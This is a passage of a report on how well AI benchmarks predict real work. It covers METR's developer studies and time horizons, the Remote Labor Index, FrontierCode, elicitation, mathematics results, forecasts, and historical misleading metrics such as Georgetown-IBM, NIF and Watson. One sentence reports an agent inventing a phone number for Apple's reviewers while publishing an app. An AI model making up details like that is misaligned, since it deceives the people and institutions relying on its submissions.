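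These caveats limit what the study can prove about the models' abilities, but they matter less when interpreting a benchmark score, because SWE-bench Verified also gives an agent one attempt without feedback. A score of 60% did not mean that an agent working alone would produce acceptable fixes for 60% of such problems.

### Do the tools make developers faster?

METR also measured directly how AI affects people's work. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

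The follow-up experiment was less successful. METR (2026) began it in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the developers had come to like the tools. The study required them to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

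The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports this view. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Between the two trials, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from about 50% to about 80%, and the effect on developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup. The score and the effect improved together, but nobody could have used the score to work out the size of the effect, or even to tell in early 2025 that it was negative.

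### One common factor

Most AI benchmark scores rise together, so benchmarks can track progress without measuring any particular kind of work. Similarly, psychologists found more than a century ago that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Factor analysis explains this pattern with a hidden quantity, called a common factor, that affects every score. A test's loading is its correlation with that factor. If two tests share only this factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.9 have a correlation of 0.81.

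*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to a public leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each being one model at one effort setting. Four of the benchmarks stand in for professional work, including GDPval, which is built from professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line. Zhu ran the main tests on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

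The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. The four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had set in advance.

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would explain. The gain disappeared with methods based on decision trees, though those fitted the data worse. The three factors also predicted the eight academic and technical benchmarks slightly better than the average did, so the gain is not evidence that the economic benchmarks measure something special.

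A buyer can therefore learn most of what a leaderboard contains from a single average. Newer models are better, so the common factor is real, but its link with release date makes it easy to mistake a newer model for one that is better at the job at hand. Zhu suggests comparing models released at about the same time.

None of this shows whether the scores predict work outside the tests, because all 12 columns are benchmarks. They could agree closely with one another and still all overstate what an office would gain.

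Many benchmark makers provide no evidence of how well their scores predict useful work. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Zhu reports that only 53.4% of them came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% gave error margins or statistical tests when they compared models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the same review found that more than half of the benchmarks relied on a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to test, or on no definition.

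### Tests closer to paid work

OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that professionals wrote in private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. Patwardhan and colleagues, who introduced GDPval in 2025, found that models were already close to human level on such tasks, which include writing, web research and administration. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) cites that result, but when it tested the same generation of models on its own benchmark, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects.

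The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, such as product designs, 3D animations and architectural drawings. Mazeika and colleagues bought 207 of them from freelancers, including the client's brief, the files and the finished work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents get the same brief and files, and human evaluators compare each result with the professional's to judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

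Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. On the private set of 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues use for scoring, that is about 95 projects, up from about 6.

The index excludes anything that requires talking to the client and jobs that evaluators can't easily judge through a web page, such as back-end programming. It covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of the projects. The index counts every project equally, but the average price is three times the median, so a few large projects account for much of the total value. An agent could complete 41% of the projects and earn well under 41% of the money. A client also doesn't know in advance which projects the agent will get right, so they have to check all of them.

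FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, is meant to include maintainers' judgment in the score. Cognition sells coding agents, so it has an interest in the results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest earn points for correctness and quality. Claude Opus 4.8 failed one task because its warning messages, though they worked as required, relied on an assumption that a later change to the code could break.

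A FrontierCode score depends heavily on which tasks the makers include. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest 50 in June 2026, compared with 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Part of that gap therefore reflects harder tasks rather than passing patches that a maintainer would refuse.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter grading. The scores of six leading models fell from between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 to between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new version. Cognition has a conflict of interest because it ranks its own model, SWE-2, but that model's fall from third place to last is some reassurance.

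Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores on both FrontierCode 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index for four models. It also gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 42.8% | 20.8% |
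| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 32.4% | 17.9% |

FrontierCode ranks the four models in the same order as the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on freelance projects. Humanity's Last Exam ranks them differently. Fable 5.1 beats GPT-6 Astra by eight points on the exam but trails it on freelance projects. Four models are too few to prove much, since two unrelated tests would agree on the order by chance one time in 24. Neither FrontierCode nor Humanity's Last Exam predicts the size of the differences in freelance work. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by less than four points on FrontierCode but completes almost twice as many freelance projects.

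### Why small gains can matter so much

Long projects punish unreliability. Suppose a project takes 20 steps, each of which must succeed, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it finishes the project with probability

0.95²⁰ = 0.36, or 36%.

At 99% per step, the agent would finish 82% of projects, so raising its score on a test of single steps from 95% to 99% would more than double the number of finished projects. The calculation is the same as the weakest-link one, with steps in place of parts. It gives one reason why the Remote Labor Index can rise sharply while scores on shorter tasks rise slowly. Most SWE-bench Verified problems would take a person less than an hour. An agent that completed each hour of work with probability 0.9 would finish an 11.5-hour project only 30% of the time.

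Agents can test their work and repair mistakes. One that fixed half of its errors would raise its effective success rate per step from 95% to 97.5% and finish 60% of the 20-step projects. Mistakes also tend to cluster in hard projects rather than occur independently, which leaves more of the easy projects without errors. The calculation therefore doesn't forecast any particular agent's success, but it explains why a benchmark of short tasks is least useful near the top of its scale. The difference between 95% and 99% matters most there, and a few faulty problems can hide it. METR's time horizon addresses this more directly by measuring the length of task an agent can complete.

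*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies the same multiplication to the evaluations themselves. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 20% when software plays the user and 25% in the grading, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and it should be treated only as that, because nobody can yet measure the grading loss for the five benchmark set-ups Caban examined. The individual failures are easier to verify. In one study Caban cites, agents that did nothing at all passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

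### The case for keeping benchmarks

METR says its merge study is not a reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. Zhu's correlations support that view, since a model that leads on several benchmarks will probably lead on the next. Some contamination also seems to have little effect on the ranking. Zhu describes a price index built from benchmark scores in which removing the suspect benchmarks left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The index itself changed substantially, so contamination distorted estimates of how fast models improve more than it distorted the ranking.

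A benchmark can't reliably rank the best systems once it is saturated, meaning they all score too high to be told apart. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported that SWE-2 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (92.8% to 89.9%) but much lower on the harder version 4 (27.3% to 57.9%). A buyer who relied on version 2.1 would have picked SWE-2, which completed fewer than half as many of the harder tasks as GPT-6 Astra.

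The other defence is that benchmarks give researchers a common goal and a way to check one another's claims. SWE-bench gave them the goal of fixing real faults in large codebases, which is closer to what programmers do than the short, self-contained puzzles that earlier coding tests mostly set.

Branford and Kraft accept that benchmarks have this influence, but argue that the prestige of a top score goes mostly to companies that can afford to compete and tempts them to game the tests. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, disclosed this until OpenAI announced a strong score on it. Their agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems was only verbal.

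These cases are examples of Goodhart's law and a good argument for private test sets and independent graders. They are a weaker argument against shared benchmarks, because without shared benchmarks a buyer would have to rely on each company's own demonstrations. Branford and Kraft themselves acknowledge that no better alternative exists so far. It is harder to defend benchmarks against the objection that they quickly stop being useful. Cognition replaced the first FrontierCode in under five months, which is long enough for a benchmark to guide research but too short for anyone to use it to measure progress over several years.

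## When do AI measurements understate what systems can do?

Tests understate what AI systems can do when even the hardest tasks are too easy, when testers spend too little to get the best performance, or when an agent fails because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. METR's time horizon, one of the most widely shared measures of AI progress, ran out of hard tasks in spring 2026. In mathematics, models nearly exhausted a famously hard benchmark and also proved open problems. Most forecasters had expected much slower progress.

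### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of human working time. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world.

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very long times less weight than an ordinary average. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours instead of two and a half.

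An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's length, and METR picks the h and β that best match the agent's passes and failures. For a task of length h, the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

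METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon on the original tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

### What the number does not mean

An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

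The horizon also depends on the kind of work. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee is about two minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to mathematical puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the puzzles and on the people who set the baseline.

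Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR times people who don't already know the code, so its task lengths are closer to the time a new hire would need than the time an experienced employee would. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result, as they did in the merge study. Some work is worth automating only if an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at such high reliability. The same author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

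*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Other people had extrapolated those horizons from a different index, so the gap is stronger evidence against the projections than against METR's measurements. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

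### How the test ran out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs a suite with tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had recorded human completion times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

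The shortage of long tasks made the results very uncertain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The method's author said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate from the larger suite was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours.

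Changing the tasks also changed earlier estimates. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In a later METR analysis, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut this to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it removed a few machine-learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 excelled. When METR instead counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the model's record. A few careless failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks.

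Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the task lengths probably inflated the horizons too, perhaps by a similar amount. A saturated test can therefore overstate or understate what a system can do, and it stops providing evidence of what the system can't do.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" with those tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an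 open-ended research task.

Because METR, an outside evaluator, had run out of hard tasks, it depended more on the developer, Anthropic, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own.

### Is a tenfold rise always the same size?

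A chart of time horizons makes every doubling look equally large. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether they are, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it.

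One analysis found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rises almost steadily elsewhere. An AI system that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do most 30-minute tasks, but a much larger one to reach 5 hours. GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, could do tasks of about an hour. Much of that increase was in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so a chart of task length exaggerates the progress of those two years compared with what followed.

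Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human times. But METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as the corrections METR found in the opposite direction would lower them. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a task any one model can do.

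### The November 2026 update

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and focuses on skills that could speed up AI research itself. The new suite has more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

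METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 with a time horizon of about 5 hours. Going from there to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or just under 11 months at 3.6 months each. That matches the gap between the two publications, even though the tasks changed. The old suite could not have measured a 40-hour horizon because it had no tasks that long.

Models were weaker on the tasks that need judgment. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to MIT Technology Review's account as relayed by Newsroom America. If so, that shows a current weakness but is a poor way to track it, because the designs could improve a great deal before the first one became useful. Factoring records likewise may not reflect progress in quantum computers below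 the threshold for error correction.

One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can apply it easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Automatic checking also makes a task suitable for a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to cover the skills that developers find easiest to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in skills that are harder to check.

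### Small budgets and accidental obstacles

Benchmarks usually measure average performance on a limited budget, but an early warning requires knowing the best a system can do with enough money, time and help. The effort to get that performance is called elicitation, and even modest changes to it can affect the results. When METR moved its original tasks from its own testing software to a different package, the measured time horizons of two OpenAI models fell, GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 minutes to 78.

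Repeated attempts can make a larger difference. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time scores 20% on a benchmark, but ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. A user who can run ten attempts and recognise a good answer is therefore much more likely to get one than the score suggests. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that for tasks like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, so a very small rise in the score could matter a great deal.

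*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) describes two other causes of low scores. The first is obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), a limit on how often an agent may use a website, or a badly designed button. If an agent has the skill to complete 90% of the tasks but such obstacles stop half of its attempts, it will score 45%. The second is cost. An experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, cost about $20,000. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model, so even $1,000 per run would add up to $1 million.

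Their alternative is the open-world evaluation, in which researchers give an agent one long task in a real setting, help it past irrelevant obstacles and study the record of what it did. In the first, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the app, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass the company's review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

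Having an AI agent develop an app and submit it to Apple cost about $1,000, but the development took only $25. The other 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent might have failed a benchmark with a limit of $100 per task, although it could write the app for a quarter of that. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it and warned that app stores should prepare for agents submitting spam in bulk.

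One success is weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single success in a single attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Open-world evaluations are also a poor way to compare models, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. It can be hard to separate the agent's work from the researchers', and the internet changes, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions a year later. Kapoor and colleagues therefore present these evaluations as a complement to benchmarks. The evaluations can show that a task has become possible, but measuring how often agents succeed at it takes many attempts.

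### Mathematics after FrontierMath

Mathematics is the best example so far of high test scores carrying over to work outside the test. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. AI systems have also solved famous open problems, so the score reflected real mathematical skill.

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks proofs (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been settled in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of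 AI results than of human ones, so AI didn't succeed mainly by searching for them.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath left a doubt about whether its models had seen the problems. Leaks can't explain the new proofs, because those proofs didn't exist before. At 94%, the benchmark also had almost no room left to distinguish a system that can settle open problems from one that can't. A reader who looked only at the score would have seen the last few percentage points and missed that questions open for decades had been settled.

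SWE-bench scores carried over less well, probably because of what counts as finished work. A correct proof settles the question even if it is ugly, while a software maintainer may reject a working patch because it is hard to read. Mathematicians also care about more than correctness. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are a proxy for understanding.

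A model that leads in mathematics also doesn't necessarily lead elsewhere. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and had the highest overall score, 166. On the software index it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Most forecasters expected too little

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

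Benchmark gaming can't explain all of this, because the forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Customers have little reason to pay for a high test score that doesn't help them, although revenue isn't a measure of ability. Eighteen months is also a short record, and forecasters who were too cautious could overcorrect in the next period.

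People who work on the measurements made the same mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, calls the writer's own recent forecasts "much too conservative". When the forecasts were made, the longest software horizon was about five hours, and the trend up to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The November update put the leading models at about twice that.

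In its original paper, METR extrapolated its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about 2030. A horizon of 40 hours would reach 167 after just over two doublings, or by mid-2027 if each takes 3.6 months. If the trend holds, METR will soon need people to complete tasks that take longer than a month. At an assumed $100 an hour, having four people each complete the same 167-hour task would cost about $67,000.

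## Which metrics have misled funders?

A machine translation demo on sixty hand-picked sentences, a set of fusion simulations and a computer's win on a television quiz show each led funders to pay for technology that was much further off than it looked. A 2005 desert race for driverless cars was a better sign, because driverless taxis did follow, but they took 15 years. In all four cases, the result didn't measure the hardest part of the work. Headline results in image recognition in 2012 and protein structure prediction in 2020 did predict wide use.

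### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations almost at once. The New York Times put the story on its front page. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the system contained only 250 stems and endings, six rules and just over 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry.

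Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, plus codes for choosing between them. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "angle" or "coal", and the program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule swapped two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general". The rules looked only at neighbouring items. The sentences included no negatives or questions, and the dictionary stored phrases such as "is determined" whole, so the program did not have to work out the verb. Hutchins judges that the rules could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. The sentences that most impressed the journalists were the 20 or so on other subjects, for which the designers had written special dictionary entries.

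Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". One newspaper also credited him with predicting that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words. This would require only 17 times as many rules for a vocabulary 80 times larger.

The 1954 demonstration was probably meant mainly to attract money, and it eventually did. Georgetown's first grant came in June 1956 from the National Science Foundation, with funds from the Central Intelligence Agency, and seems to have been prompted by Soviet interest in the subject. Within months the researchers gave up the demonstration's coding scheme. *Language and Machines* (1966), by ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996)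 estimates that research on translation itself received nearer $12 million to $13 million, since the total includes computer equipment, loosely related linguistics and the committee's own $59,000.

In 1962 Georgetown's machine translations still needed human correction, and the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than human translation. Readers of uncorrected physics translations were 21% slower than readers of human ones, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it well.

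Translation wasn't holding up the government's reading of Russian science either. The main government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine translations took 109 days on average, but ALPAC traced the delays to correction, production and queues, so a faster computer would hardly have shortened the wait.

ALPAC's own view was too narrow, because it considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian and ignored trade and every other language. In 1977 Canada, which publishes official information in English and French, started using a system called Météo to translate its weather forecasts. ALPAC also printed the 1954 sentences beside the output of four later systems and pointed out that the older ones were more readable. But the later systems, two of which were still prototypes, were translating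 text that nobody had prepared for them. Hutchins considers the comparison perhaps a major flaw in the report. The 1954 demonstration misled funders by making success look close, and later by making newer work look like a step backwards.

According to Hutchins, substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about 20 years after ALPAC reported. The committee wasn't solely responsible, since the journal Science reported in 1967 that sponsors had already been cutting their spending for four or five years. Machine translation became a mass product only in this century, and by 2016 Google's service had more than 500 million users.

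### Ninety-three per cent of the way to ignition

The National Ignition Campaign began in 2005 to achieve ignition at NIF, the laser that later set the fusion gain records. The campaign defined ignition as a scientific gain of at least 1. *Livermore lab nears launch of fusion quest* (Bohan, 2010) reports that an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which paid for the laser, told Congress in 2006 that $423 million of the agency's funding request would go "to achieve the ignition milestone" in 2010.

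Congress also received a progress figure every year. The Department of Energy's *Inertial Confinement Fusion Ignition and High Yield Campaign*, the budget request for 2011, put cumulative progress towards demonstrating ignition at 71% in 2006, 80% in 2007, 86% in 2008 and 93% in 2009, with 100% due in 2010. The table defined the end point as completing a first attempt at ignition, so the percentage measured preparation and would have reached 100% even if the attempt failed. In its next request, the department moved the ignition goal to the 2012 financial year and left out the table because it was revising its measures.

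A measure based on the physics was much less encouraging. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) describes a factor that combines the number of neutrons a shot produces with how densely the implosion packs the fuel. The factor equals 1 for a shot that releases a megajoule of fusion energy. In July 2012, two and a half months before the deadline, it was 0.1.

The officials' confidence came from simulations, which predicted that the 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules of laser energy planned for the first attempt would be enough. But the models were wrong about the implosion. The design called for a speed of 370 kilometres a second, but above 300, capsule material mixed into the fuel and sharply cut the yield. At the end of 2012, neutron yields were still three to ten times too low to start the fuel heating itself, according to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012), and the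 fuel reached only half the required pressure. The laser had exceeded its specifications, so the bottleneck was knowledge of how the target behaves, which neither the laser's records nor the progress percentage measured.

Congress did get warnings that ignition in 2010 was unlikely. *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, reports that JASON, a panel of independent scientists, reached that conclusion in 2005 and again in 2009. GAO also cautioned that simulations could not predict the results of real attempts. A month before the report came out, the head of the nuclear security agency told a senator that the coming experiments would be "credible", meaning "we have no reason to believe it's not going to work". When the experiments began that September, the capsules did not contain enough deuterium and tritium to ignite.

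*GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (Physics Today, 2010) reports that the building had cost $3.5 billion, $1.4 billion more than the 1997 estimate. The campaign's budget grew from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion. *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress* (Broad, 2012) reports that the laser had cost taxpayers more than $5 billion by the deadline of 30 September 2012. The laboratory's director told Broad that the deadline was like promising a cure for cancer by a certain date. That is a fair description of research, but since at least 2005 the laboratory had been giving 2010 as the year of its first attempt.

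The missed deadline was also a misleading signal. Stephen Bodner, who had run a rival laser programme, told Broad that continued funding at the same level made no sense. A National Academies committee concluded that the miss did not reduce the long-term technical prospects of laser fusion. The committee was closer to the truth, as NIF met the campaign's definition in December 2022, ten years late and using 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, about 60% to 70% more than planned for 2010. At the running cost Broad gives, $290 million a year, the extra decade cost roughly $2.9 billion.

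### From a quiz show to a cancer ward

In February 2011 Watson, an IBM computer, beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 against their $24,000 and $21,600. Watson had not seen the clues before, so the match was a fair test of its ability to answer quiz questions. It searched about 200 million stored pages, scored many possible answers and pressed the buzzer only when its confidence was high enough.

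Hospitals and IBM's investors took Watson's Jeopardy! win as a sign that it could soon advise doctors. But a quiz clue has one correct answer, known in advance, and gives all the necessary information in a sentence or two. A cancer patient's history is spread over notes, scans and laboratory reports, some of them missing or contradictory, and specialists can disagree about the treatment. Doctors also have to make decisions about difficult cases, while Watson could usually skip clues when it was unsure of the answer.

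MD Anderson Cancer Center began working with IBM in 2012 on a system to recommend treatments and match patients to clinical trials. The University of Texas System, which owns the hospital, audited the project in 2016. By then MD Anderson had paid outside firms $62.1 million, including $39.2 million to IBM under a contract that started at $2.4 million. Doctors were not using the system to treat patients. The developers had built it to work with the hospital's old electronic records system, which the hospital replaced in 2016.

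The auditors said they were not judging the system's science, so the case doesn't prove that Watson gave bad advice. They also found irregular purchasing, and some of the waste was ordinary mismanagement. Evidence of bad advice comes from Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering hospital in New York. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, from internal IBM documents, that the system was trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real records and had made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health data companies. In 2022 it agreed to sell most of that business, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

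### The desert race

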